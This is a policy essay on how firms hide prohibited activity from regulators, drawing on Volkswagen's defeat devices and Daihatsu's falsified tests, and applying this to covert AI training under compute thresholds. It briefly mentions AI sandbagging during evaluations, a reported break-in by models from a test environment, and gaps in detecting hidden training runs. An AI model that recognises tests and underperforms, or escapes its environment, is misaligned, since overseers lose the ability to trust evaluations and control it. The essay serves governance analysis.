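# How companies hide prohibited activity from regulators, and what it implies for covert AI training

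## The comparison and the limits on AI training that exist today

Covert AI training means training an AI model in breach of a legal limit and hiding this from the authority that enforces the limit. Some researchers and legislators want such limits because they fear that the most capable models could cause disasters or escape human control. A limit does little good if companies can secretly ignore it. Neither California nor the European Union caps AI training today, so neither has a record of companies breaking a cap. But companies have hidden plenty of other prohibited activity from regulators, and courts and investigators have documented some of it in detail.

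Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that ran the emission controls properly during official tests and weakened them on the road. The Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE shipped American equipment to Iran through other firms, in breach of US law, and pleaded guilty in 2017. US prosecutors accused its larger rival Huawei of using a company it controlled to hide its business in Iran. Other firms hid violations in their manufacturing processes, which outsiders could not check by buying and testing a product.

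These cases are limited as evidence because they include only violations that were exposed. A company that hid a violation for thirty years and was never caught appears in no court file. The files on exposed violations can look much the same whether investigators find nine in ten hidden violations or only one in ten. This selection bias probably makes companies seem worse at keeping secrets than they are, and the statistical corrections for it are rough. Each case proves that a secret of that size could last as long as it did, but not that such secrets are usually exposed.

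### What a training run is and how to count it

A large AI model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training run sets them. For a language model, the computer feeds in text cut into short pieces called tokens, has the model predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers usually start with one long run on a large, broad dataset (pre-training) and then refine the model in shorter stages.

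Large-scale AI training needs many specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 10,000 would cost roughly $300 million. They would also draw about 10 megawatts of power. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about that size, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A company also needs training data and engineers who can keep thousands of chips working on one job.

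Most legal thresholds use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two ways of estimating it. One starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak number of operations each can perform per second, and U the share of that peak they achieve on average. The other starts from the model. For some common kinds of language model,

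C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, one of the Commission's examples, comes out at about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Neither formula settles what belongs in the total. The European Commission counts the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic data, including the samples it throws away. It leaves out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. It also accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. Companies near a threshold therefore have some leeway for honest disagreement, which a dishonest company can exploit, but this leeway can't excuse a run at ten times the threshold.

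Legislators chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can in principle check it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, still describes it as the best available measure for estimating a model's capability before release. But the study finds that compute is becoming a weaker guide to capability, partly because newer models gain much of their ability from the computing they do while answering a question. Algorithms also improve each year, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model. A cap on training compute would therefore permit increasingly capable models unless the authority kept lowering it.

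### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, the company should estimate the compute before the main run begins, so the notice may fall due before training ends. The company must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order their recall from the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the National Law Review, a 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the Act but not these duties.

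None of these duties forbids a company from training a model of any size. They also fall on a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who places a model on the market. That definition does not fit well when a company keeps a model entirely in-house.

California regulates more of what happens inside the company. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers a developer once it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic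 risk.

SB 53 contains no ban on training either. Its penalty is capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it. California has also asked its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions, preferring ones that people outside the developer can verify.

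On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three serious AI bills before Congress. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, but would not limit training. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a training limit. It would let a federal AI centre make companies set and obey bounds on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development, which include compute. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In September, senators saw no movement on that proposal or on two other AI bills, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

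The White House has relied on promises from AI companies. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation through internal controls and independent audits. The signatories have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and they have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The accord sets no cap on training, so a company could train a larger model than it admitted without breaching one.

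American export controls do include prohibitions, but these apply to hardware. Baker and colleagues note that the controls restrict sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang denied knowing of it. The allegation resembles the ZTE case more than it resembles secret training.

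An outright ban has only been proposed. A treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. The ban would apply well below today's frontier, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

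The hardware formula converts these thresholds into training time on a given number of chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. At 40% of that peak, 10,000 H100s would reach each threshold in the time shown.

| Training compute | Rule | Effect of crossing the threshold | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | About 40 minutes |
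| 10^24 FLOP | The same treaty | Prohibition | About 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, in force | Notification, risk evaluation, incident reports, security | About 4 weeks |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53, in force | Published plans, reports to the state, incident reports | About 9 months |

The strictest rule would also be the hardest to police. A company could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month with 1,000 chips, which draw about a tenth of the power at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. The treaty's 16-chip rule partly addresses this problem, because 16 H100s running at the same efficiency would need about five years to reach the banned level.

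### How a regulator learns what a company is doing

A regulator can read what the company reports, test what it sells, or inspect the places where it works. Whistleblowers can add to any of these, and both California and the EU have provisions for them.

Reports are the easiest check to defeat, and current AI law relies heavily on them. The EU's AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the AI Act, sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A company can defeat a report by omitting something or writing down a false number, and only a few people need to handle the document. Keeping up the lie under questioning is harder, because the computation estimated from the number of chips and the hours they ran should roughly match the computation estimated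 from the size of the model and the amount of data. Erben and colleagues include this comparison among the checks on declared runs, but it doesn't help with a run that the company never declared.

The EU's dependence on what companies choose to disclose has already drawn a complaint. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

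Product tests do not depend on the company's word, but the company can build the product to pass them, as Volkswagen did. The AI counterpart is sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability during an evaluation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) lists it among the open problems of model testing. Even without sandbagging, a test measures what a model can do, which gives only a rough idea of how much compute went into it. Staffing also limits oversight. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation to have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

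A company can also avoid product tests by releasing nothing. Volkswagen's violation was in the cars it sold, so anyone could buy one and measure its emissions on the road. With a secret training run, the violation would be the training itself, and outsiders would have no product to test until the company sold access to the model. Meanwhile, it could use the model privately, for instance to write software or do research.

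Inspection is the method with the least support in current law. The Commission's list of its enforcement powers does not include visits to data centres, and SB 53 does not provide for them. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and the proposed treaty would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. To deceive these evaluators or inspectors, a company would have to disguise the forbidden run as permitted work at a known site or carry it out at a hidden one. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems because disguise requires false records and cooperative staff at the site, while a hidden site requires chips and electricity that nobody traces.

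Inspectors could not yet rely on technology to detect disguised training. Harack and colleagues judge that if a government imposed rules on data-centre computation today, compliance could not be verified, but that it could be after about five years of serious effort. Inspectors looking for hidden sites would also want to know where the chips are. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Small and ordinary buyers probably own most of those, but a month-long training run up to the treaty's limit would need only about a thousand chips.

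## Why firms break rules and then hide it

Whether a company would exploit gaps like these depends partly on what it expects to gain and lose. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of that choice in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted 1974), Becker treats tax evasion and white-collar crime in the same way as robbery. People commit an offence, he assumes, if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders need not have unusual motives, only different costs and benefits. He writes the expected value of an offence as

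EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, and U a function that converts money into how much the offender values it. For a company that cares only about average profit, this reduces to a simple test. A violation pays if

G > p · F

where G is the extra profit from breaking the law and F is the penalty.

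Suppose a manufacturer can gain $200 million by leaving out a part that the law requires. It has a 25% chance of getting caught, and the penalty is $1 billion. The expected penalty is $250 million, so the violation loses $50 million on average. Now suppose the gain comes at once but the penalty comes eight years later. If the company discounts future money at 10% a year, $1 billion in eight years is worth about $467 million today. The expected penalty falls to about $117 million, and the violation now makes about $83 million on average. The company would break even at a 43% chance of getting caught, up from 20% without the delay. An individual manager may discount the penalty even more steeply, because the bonus arrives this year and the manager may have left before an investigation starts.

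The same calculation applies to hiding a violation. If a $1 billion penalty would come at once, a cover-up that cuts the chance of getting caught from 25% to 10% saves the manufacturer $150 million on average. The manufacturer gains from almost any cover-up that costs less than that, unless the cover-up itself adds to the penalty. Once the violation has happened, executives compare the certain cost of confessing with the uncertain cost of silence. If confessing costs $300 million and silence carries a 25% chance of losing $1 billion, silence looks cheaper, at $250 million on average, even to executives who would never have approved the violation. Rewards for informants and leniency for companies that confess are meant to change this comparison.

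Becker also compared catching more offenders with punishing them more harshly. In his model, offenders who dislike risk respond more to harsher punishment, and those who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction. Harsher punishment is cheaper for the state because it requires fewer police and courts. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so once a fine exceeds that amount, only better detection can deter it further.

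### Targets, rivals and success

Becker's formula takes the gain from a violation as given, so it doesn't explain why breaking the law suddenly becomes tempting to people who have obeyed it for years. One reason is a target they cannot meet honestly. *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) tested the effect of such targets on 154 students. In each of seven rounds, the students had one minute to make as many words as they could from seven letters. The researchers told one group to do its best and gave the other two a goal of nine words a round, a level that only about the top tenth of performances in a pilot had reached. Students in one of these two groups also earned $2 for each round in which they met the goal.

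The students then checked their own work and reported anonymously whether they had made nine words. Those offered a bonus paid themselves from an envelope of cash. The researchers could still check each claim against the words the student had made, because they had given every student a unique set of letters in a final round.

| Group | Students who overstated at least once | False claims when a student had made eight words |
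|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 15% |
| Goal of nine words | 22.7% | 34% |
| Goal of nine words, with bonus | 30.2% | 48% |

Students with a goal lied most often when they had just missed it. The difference between the paid and unpaid goals was not statistically significant, so the goal itself may have mattered more than the money. Students with goals overstated their results much more often than they understated them, so carelessness doesn't explain the pattern.

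The result counts against a narrow reading of Becker, which predicts that with $2 on offer and no apparent chance of punishment, every student on the bonus would claim it every time. About 70% of them never made a false claim. Becker can answer that his "income" includes psychic rewards, so guilt reduces it. But then nobody can use the formula to predict behaviour without knowing how guilty people will feel. The evidence is also limited, because the experiment involved only students and small sums, and the difference between the unpaid goal and no goal only just reached statistical significance.

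Competition can add to the pressure when customers benefit from the violation. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price the state sets. A garage cannot attract drivers with a cheaper test, but it can pass a car that should fail and keep the owner's repair business. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles of a facility raised its pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since about 7% of cars failed, that is roughly one extra pass for every 100 cars that should have failed.

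Garages in crowded areas might have differed in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs that competition was the cause. Police departments, universities and other organisations that tested only their own vehicles did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby. The effect was also concentrated in cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier for mechanics to manipulate. Garages in their first year responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. About three-quarters of new garages left the market within two years, so they had little time to build a reputation for honest work.

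Each rival still added only a little to cheating that was already common. Earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York, cited by Bennett and colleagues, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Stricter standards can also increase cheating if nobody checks the testers. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

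Manufacturers face competitive pressure too. *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (Kellogg Insight) describes research that combined cars' actual emissions with measures of competition, such as the number of similar cars a buyer could choose. In the researchers' models, fiercer competition was associated with more cheating.

*Why "good" firms do bad things* (Mishina, Dykes and colleagues, 2010) found that large US manufacturers that performed better than their own aspirations or outsiders' expectations were more likely to break the law, even though they had more to lose. The study covered 194 companies from 1990 to 1999 and found almost 500 illegal acts in newspapers, official filings and legal newsletters, according to strategy+business' *Doing Well by Doing Bad*. Beating outsiders' expectations had a stronger effect on prominent companies, meaning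 those on *Fortune* magazine's list of most admired companies. Mishina and colleagues suggest that successful executives fear falling back and may also come to think they are infallible.

Differences in detection could explain part of this result. The study counted convictions and settlements, according to 3BL Media's *Quarterly Pressures Turn Good Execs Bad*. If journalists and prosecutors watch famous companies more closely, those companies will appear more often in such data even if they break the law no more often than others.

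### Small breaches that become routine

People who fake a number to meet a target usually know that they are breaking a rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people can stop noticing that they are breaking rules. Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. She expected to find misconduct by calculating managers, because the official inquiry had described production pressure and broken rules, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded instead that the launch was a disastrous mistake.

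The fault was in the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had been finding and fixing problems with them since the late 1970s, according to Astronomy, but new ones kept appearing. Each safe return made the remaining damage look more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to treat a departure from its own standards as normal because nothing bad has happened yet.

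The Challenger case is weak evidence about concealment because, in Vaughan's account, NASA's managers were not knowingly hiding a violation. But normalization can lead to concealment later. Once a breach has become routine, an honest answer to a regulator may expose years of violations, which gives staff a reason to lie even if they never set out to break the law.

### Daihatsu's falsified safety tests

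Several of these pressures were at work at Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary. A carmaker normally needs to have a model certified before it can mass-produce it. Examiners attend some of the tests, and for others the company submits its own results. In 2023 Daihatsu appointed a committee of two lawyers and a former transport official to investigate cheating in these tests. That December the committee, ダイハツ工業 第三者委員会, published its full report, *調査報告書* (2023), and a summary, *調査報告書（概要版）* (2023).

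The committee found 174 irregularities besides those Daihatsu had already admitted. Staff had put false information in test documents in 143 cases, tampered with cars or equipment in 28 and manipulated the underlying data in three. The oldest case dated from 1989, and the number of cases rose from 2014. Toyota counted 64 affected models in *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023).

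In some side-impact tests, the computer that was supposed to trigger the airbags wasn't ready, so staff set them off with a timer. For one hybrid model, they submitted the passenger's side result as the driver's side result because they didn't have time or a spare car for another test. In a pedestrian-safety test, the impact was faster than the rules allowed, which made the test harder. The car still passed, but staff recorded a lower speed to avoid explaining the discrepancy.

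Most of Daihatsu's cheating saved time rather than getting an unsafe design approved. In *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (2023), Japan's transport ministry reported Daihatsu's own checks on 142 irregularities in Japanese type-approval applications. In 141 of them, Daihatsu found that the cars met the standards or that the stated values were sound. In the remaining case, the car may not have met the safety rules.

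The committee blamed extreme schedule pressure. Daihatsu saw fast development as its advantage over competitors, and it pushed for even more speed after the success of its Mira e:S in 2011. It planned its schedules as if every stage would go smoothly. Certification came last and the sales date was fixed, so delays in earlier stages left less time for certification. Crash-test staff had so few cars to destroy that they had to pass each test the first time. Daihatsu had also been cutting its certification and crash-test staff since about 2011.

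Employees had little reason to report these problems. Some told the committee that managers answered bad news with "So?" and asked how the employees would still meet the deadline. Anyone who said a deadline was impossible had to write explanations on top of their normal work. Toyota acknowledged that the growing number of cars it ordered from Daihatsu after 2013 may have added to the burden, and that it had not known what was happening in certification.

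The company's checks also failed. From 2013, the safety department ran many of the crash tests, wrote up the results and prepared the official documents. Nobody outside the department compared the results with those documents. Internal auditors reviewed certification in 2018 and concluded that existing checks left no room for falsification. Employees used the internal hotline 1,968 times between January 2011 and June 2023, but the committee found no hotline reports of the falsified tests, only some suggestions about what caused the falsification. In 2022 the hotline's managers sent about 60% of the cases they investigated back to the department concerned. One employee told the committee that such reports ended in a cover-up or a hunt for the informant.

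An insider exposed the cheating by going to an outside organisation, which alerted Daihatsu. The company admitted the first cases in April 2023 and halted shipments of all its models that December. In January 2024, the transport ministry ordered the company to overhaul its prevention measures and report on them every quarter.

### Who gives the order

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan traces the reliance on punishment to the view that managers break the law after weighing costs and benefits, which she calls the "amoral calculator" view. She objects that it concentrates on consequences and ignores how people form their preferences. An organisation's structure and culture shape what its members notice and what they consider acceptable.

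The dispute affects where investigators should look. If rational choice is the better account, they should expect to find that someone with authority over the budget approved the violation, told few people and took care to hide it. Larger penalties or better detection should deter that person. If organisations drift into violations, investigators should expect many small breaches by junior staff, and may find that nobody ordered them. A larger fine on the company may have little effect on those staff because they never think about it.

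Daihatsu's record mostly fits drift. The committee traced the cheating to front-line staff up to the level of group leader, with rare exceptions one level higher, and found no sign that more senior managers had ordered or tolerated it. The concealment was often crude. When Daihatsu finally compared its internal results with its official documents, it easily found the false side-impact result.

Yet some of the staff knew they were cheating and deliberately hid it. To pass one side-impact test, they had cut notches into the back of the door panels so that the panels would break without sharp edges. A person involved learned that someone had reported the practice and that an investigation might follow. Staff then fitted normal panels for the examiner's inspection and cut the notches afterwards, before the next day's test.

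Becker's formula describes these employees reasonably well if it uses what they, rather than the company, stood to gain or lose. A missed deadline meant certain trouble, and nobody was checking the papers. Executives had created those incentives without ordering anyone to cheat. In August 2020 and January 2021, Daihatsu's top three executives attended meetings where staff warned that proper certification needed a longer schedule. The company added two weeks. The committee blamed executives first and described the employees as victims of management.

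The finding that no senior manager knew calls for some caution, because Daihatsu appointed the committee and the committee could not compel anyone to talk. It interviewed 147 people, surveyed more than 3,600 and searched the data of 37 people, so it had a fair chance of finding a direct order. But it also said that managers in similar cases at other companies had given improper instructions. The next section covers Volkswagen's engineers, who could not meet emissions limits within their other constraints.

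A company would find it hard to drift into a large covert training run, because someone senior would have to approve committing perhaps $300 million worth of chips to it for weeks or months. It could more easily drift into undercounting its training compute. The European Commission leaves failed experiments out of a model's training compute, so a team under pressure could classify a little more of its work as experimental each time, until its reports bore little relation to what it had trained.

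### The pressures on AI developers

No law caps AI training, so the evidence about how developers would respond to a cap is indirect. Current penalties would do little to deter a rich company. California's maximum fine of $1 million would add little to the cost of the chips, even if the state were certain to catch a hidden run. The EU's maximum fine is larger and rises with turnover. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, but if it had a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be at most $60 million.

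Rivals already influence how much caution developers are willing to promise. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and said it would announce any such change. This was an open policy about voluntary rules, not evidence of cheating, but it shows a leading developer making its own restraint depend partly on what others do. Under a training cap, companies would have trouble seeing whether their rivals complied, and suspicion alone could create the same pressure to relax their own restraint.

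Under the White House accord, AI companies are to hire their own outside auditors, which could recreate part of New York's problem. An auditor who fears losing a client has a reason to be lenient, as does a garage with a competitor nearby. A government could weaken that incentive by assigning the auditors itself, or by stopping companies from replacing an auditor who reports a problem.

Daihatsu's committee recommended remedies that would also suit AI companies. It wanted schedules that allowed for delays when problems arose, and people outside the development department to check official documents against test results, possibly without warning. It also wanted the company to send fewer hotline complaints back to the department they concerned. In an AI company, staff who do not report to the training team could compare the team's reported compute with chip records. Daihatsu separated certification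 from development in June 2023, but the committee warned that another part of the reorganisation, which split performance development from evaluation, might change little in practice.

Schweitzer and colleagues advise managers to be most vigilant when employees are close to a goal or a deadline. For a training cap, that would mean checking runs that companies report as just under the limit, where a small lie is enough to hide a violation. This check would miss undeclared runs.

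## A product designed to pass the test: Volkswagen's diesel cars

At Volkswagen, the head of a department approved the cheating in a meeting, whereas Daihatsu's committee found no senior manager who had ordered it. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three US felonies, and in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* it accepted a 30-page Statement of Facts as true. The statement describes in detail how the deception began and who approved it, but it covers only American law and cars sold in the United States, and prosecutors were still investigating individuals when they agreed to it.

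### An engine that could not meet the limit

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm people's lungs. In 1998 the United States adopted much stricter NOx limits, which carmakers had to meet in full by the 2007 model year. For Volkswagen's small diesel cars the limit was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

Selling diesel cars in America was an important goal for Volkswagen, and by 2006 its engineers were designing a 2.0-litre engine for that market. The managers in charge realised that they could not design a car that would both meet the new limit and attract enough American buyers.

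The conflict was clearest in a larger 3.0-litre engine developed by Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. Audi's cars cleaned their exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water. Injecting more of it removes more NOx, but this requires either a bigger tank, which takes up boot space, or more frequent refills. Audi could have obeyed the law by accepting one of these inconveniences, but its engineers programmed the cars to inject enough AdBlue during official tests and less on the road.

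### How the software recognised a test

A carmaker cannot sell a model in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). California's Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own certificates. The carmaker applies for each model year and submits its results from the official emissions test. It must also describe and justify every function that changes the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. Some of these functions are legal, for instance because they protect the engine from damage. A function that weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason is a defeat device, and the EPA will not certify a car that has one.

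Volkswagen's staff described the cars' emission controls to both agencies in detail but left out the software that switched those controls. The company certified each year that the cars met the limits, and it labeled the engines to tell customs officers the same.

In the official test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The main American schedule lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 17.8 kilometres and never goes above about 91 kilometres an hour. Regulators publish it so that every manufacturer faces the same test and any laboratory can repeat it. Volkswagen's engineers therefore knew exactly what a test would look like. Their software compared the car's behaviour with the published schedules. It ran the emission controls fully if the two matched and weakened them if they didn't.

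A more independent tester would not have solved the problem, because the cars would have passed even if CARB or the EPA had run the standard test on rollers. The EPA's rules for checking cars already in use relied on rollers too. To catch the cheating, somebody had to test the cars in a way the software was not programmed to recognise. An AI model that recognised evaluations and deliberately underperformed only during them would pose the same problem.

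Volkswagen also had to update the software. In 2012 parts began to fail in some customers' cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which the exhaust system was not built to do for long. The engineers therefore made the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software recognised a test. They also made the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, because drivers don't steer during a test on rollers. A senior manager approved the change in April 2013. Volkswagen installed it in new cars and later in existing ones during maintenance, telling owners and regulators that the update would improve the cars.

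The Statement of Facts reports about 585,000 affected cars in the United States, roughly 5% of the 11 million worldwide. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx and the 3.0-litre cars up to nine times.

### Who knew

Volkswagen's engineers borrowed the idea from Audi. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that Audi's function was purely a way to beat the test and that they could not use it in that form for the American project. Other employees objected that year. In November, engineers briefed the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand, who decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. The team argued about the project again in October 2007, and the next head of the department also approved it.

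Four people headed that department between May 2005 and September 2015, and according to the Statement of Facts, all four knew about the software. The one who approved it in 2006 left the post five months later, before Volkswagen sold any of the cars in America and more than eight years before the EPA made the violation public.

More people learned about the software partly because it caused problems. When parts failed in 2012, the engineers had to explain the software to the new head of engine development and to a manager in quality and product safety. Both told the engineers to destroy the document they had used. Some employees objected again when the steering-wheel check was proposed. But the Statement of Facts describes nobody raising an objection with a regulator until August 2015, when an employee ignored instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently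 on rollers.

The Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* charges six managers. They include the former head of Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, which submitted applications for certificates, and an employee in the certification group in Germany. If the charges are right, some of the people who dealt with regulators knew what they were hiding. The indictment also lists several names that managers allegedly used for the software, including "acoustic function" and "switch logic", which would have meant little to an outsider.

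Some insiders worked for IAV, an engineering firm in Berlin that helped create the software. Volkswagen owned half of IAV and was its largest customer, so IAV had little independence and a strong reason to stay quiet. The Statement of Facts refers to IAV only as "Company A". In December 2018, IAV agreed to plead guilty in the United States and pay a $35 million fine.

It is less clear how far knowledge spread above the engineering managers. The "supervisors" in the Statement of Facts all ranked below Volkswagen's main management board, and Volkswagen did not admit in the statement that any board member knew. The total number of people who knew is also uncertain. By January 2017 the company had dismissed six people, suspended eight and disciplined three others, but some of the six had only failed to supervise colleagues. One of the managers who knew was in charge of about 10,000 employees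 by 2013, most of whom did not need to know how the exhaust software worked.

### The road tests

The people who exposed Volkswagen were trying to show that diesel cars could be clean. European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times as much NOx as European limits allowed. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, wanted to test diesel cars sold in the United States, where limits were stricter. According to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), the ICCT hoped to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible.

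The ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University for about $69,000. The team had planned to work near its campus and in Florida, but moved to California because it could find suitable cars there. The move also gave it access to CARB's laboratory, where it could test some of the same cars on rollers.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of three cars between March and May 2013. The researchers rented a Volkswagen Jetta and a BMW, and borrowed a Volkswagen Passat from a private owner. The Jetta had a trap that stored NOx and then broke it down, while the other two cars injected urea. They checked all three cars for fault codes and found none.

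They then fitted each car with a portable emissions measurement system, which samples the exhaust while the car is moving. In the Volkswagens, the equipment and two people weighed about 310 kilograms. To check the system, the researchers ran it in the Passat alongside CARB's laboratory instruments. Over the European test schedule, the two NOx readings differed by about 5%, far too little to explain the road results.

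They used five routes and drove most of them at least twice. The downtown Los Angeles route was especially useful because it closely followed the streets on which engineers had based the official American test. The table gives average NOx emissions in grams per kilometre; the limit was about 0.043.

| Test | Jetta | Passat | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, Los Angeles | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
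| Downtown Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| Downtown San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | Not tested |
| Downtown San Francisco | Not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |
| Official test in the laboratory | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not tested |

Thompson and colleagues found that on the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. Yet both cars easily passed the official test. In downtown Los Angeles, the Jetta emitted about 45 times as much NOx per kilometre as it had in the laboratory, and the Passat about 50 times as much. The official test begins with a cold engine, which normally increases emissions, whereas the researchers warmed up the cars before each road test. This difference should have made emissions lower on the road.

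They also considered whether the cars' particle filters could be responsible. These filters periodically burn off soot, and the Jetta emitted more NOx when this happened. But on a run in the hills when the filter didn't burn off any soot, the car still emitted 1.38 grams of NOx per kilometre, about 32 times the limit.

The BMW made the Volkswagens look worse because it stayed near the limit on three of its four routes, despite being a much heavier car. But it emitted about ten times the limit in the hills, so a high reading on one route did not prove cheating. Many European diesels also polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, which made it easier to mistake Volkswagen's deception for a familiar engineering problem.

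In their report, Thompson and colleagues took the clean laboratory results as further confirmation that the Volkswagens were working as intended, and they did not suspect fraud. They suggested that the Passat might have done so much worse than the BMW because it had a different control strategy, a different type of catalyst or a catalyst that was too small. They also suggested that it might inject less urea to save fluid, which was close to what Audi's engineers had done in the 3.0-litre cars. They warned that three cars were too few for general conclusions.

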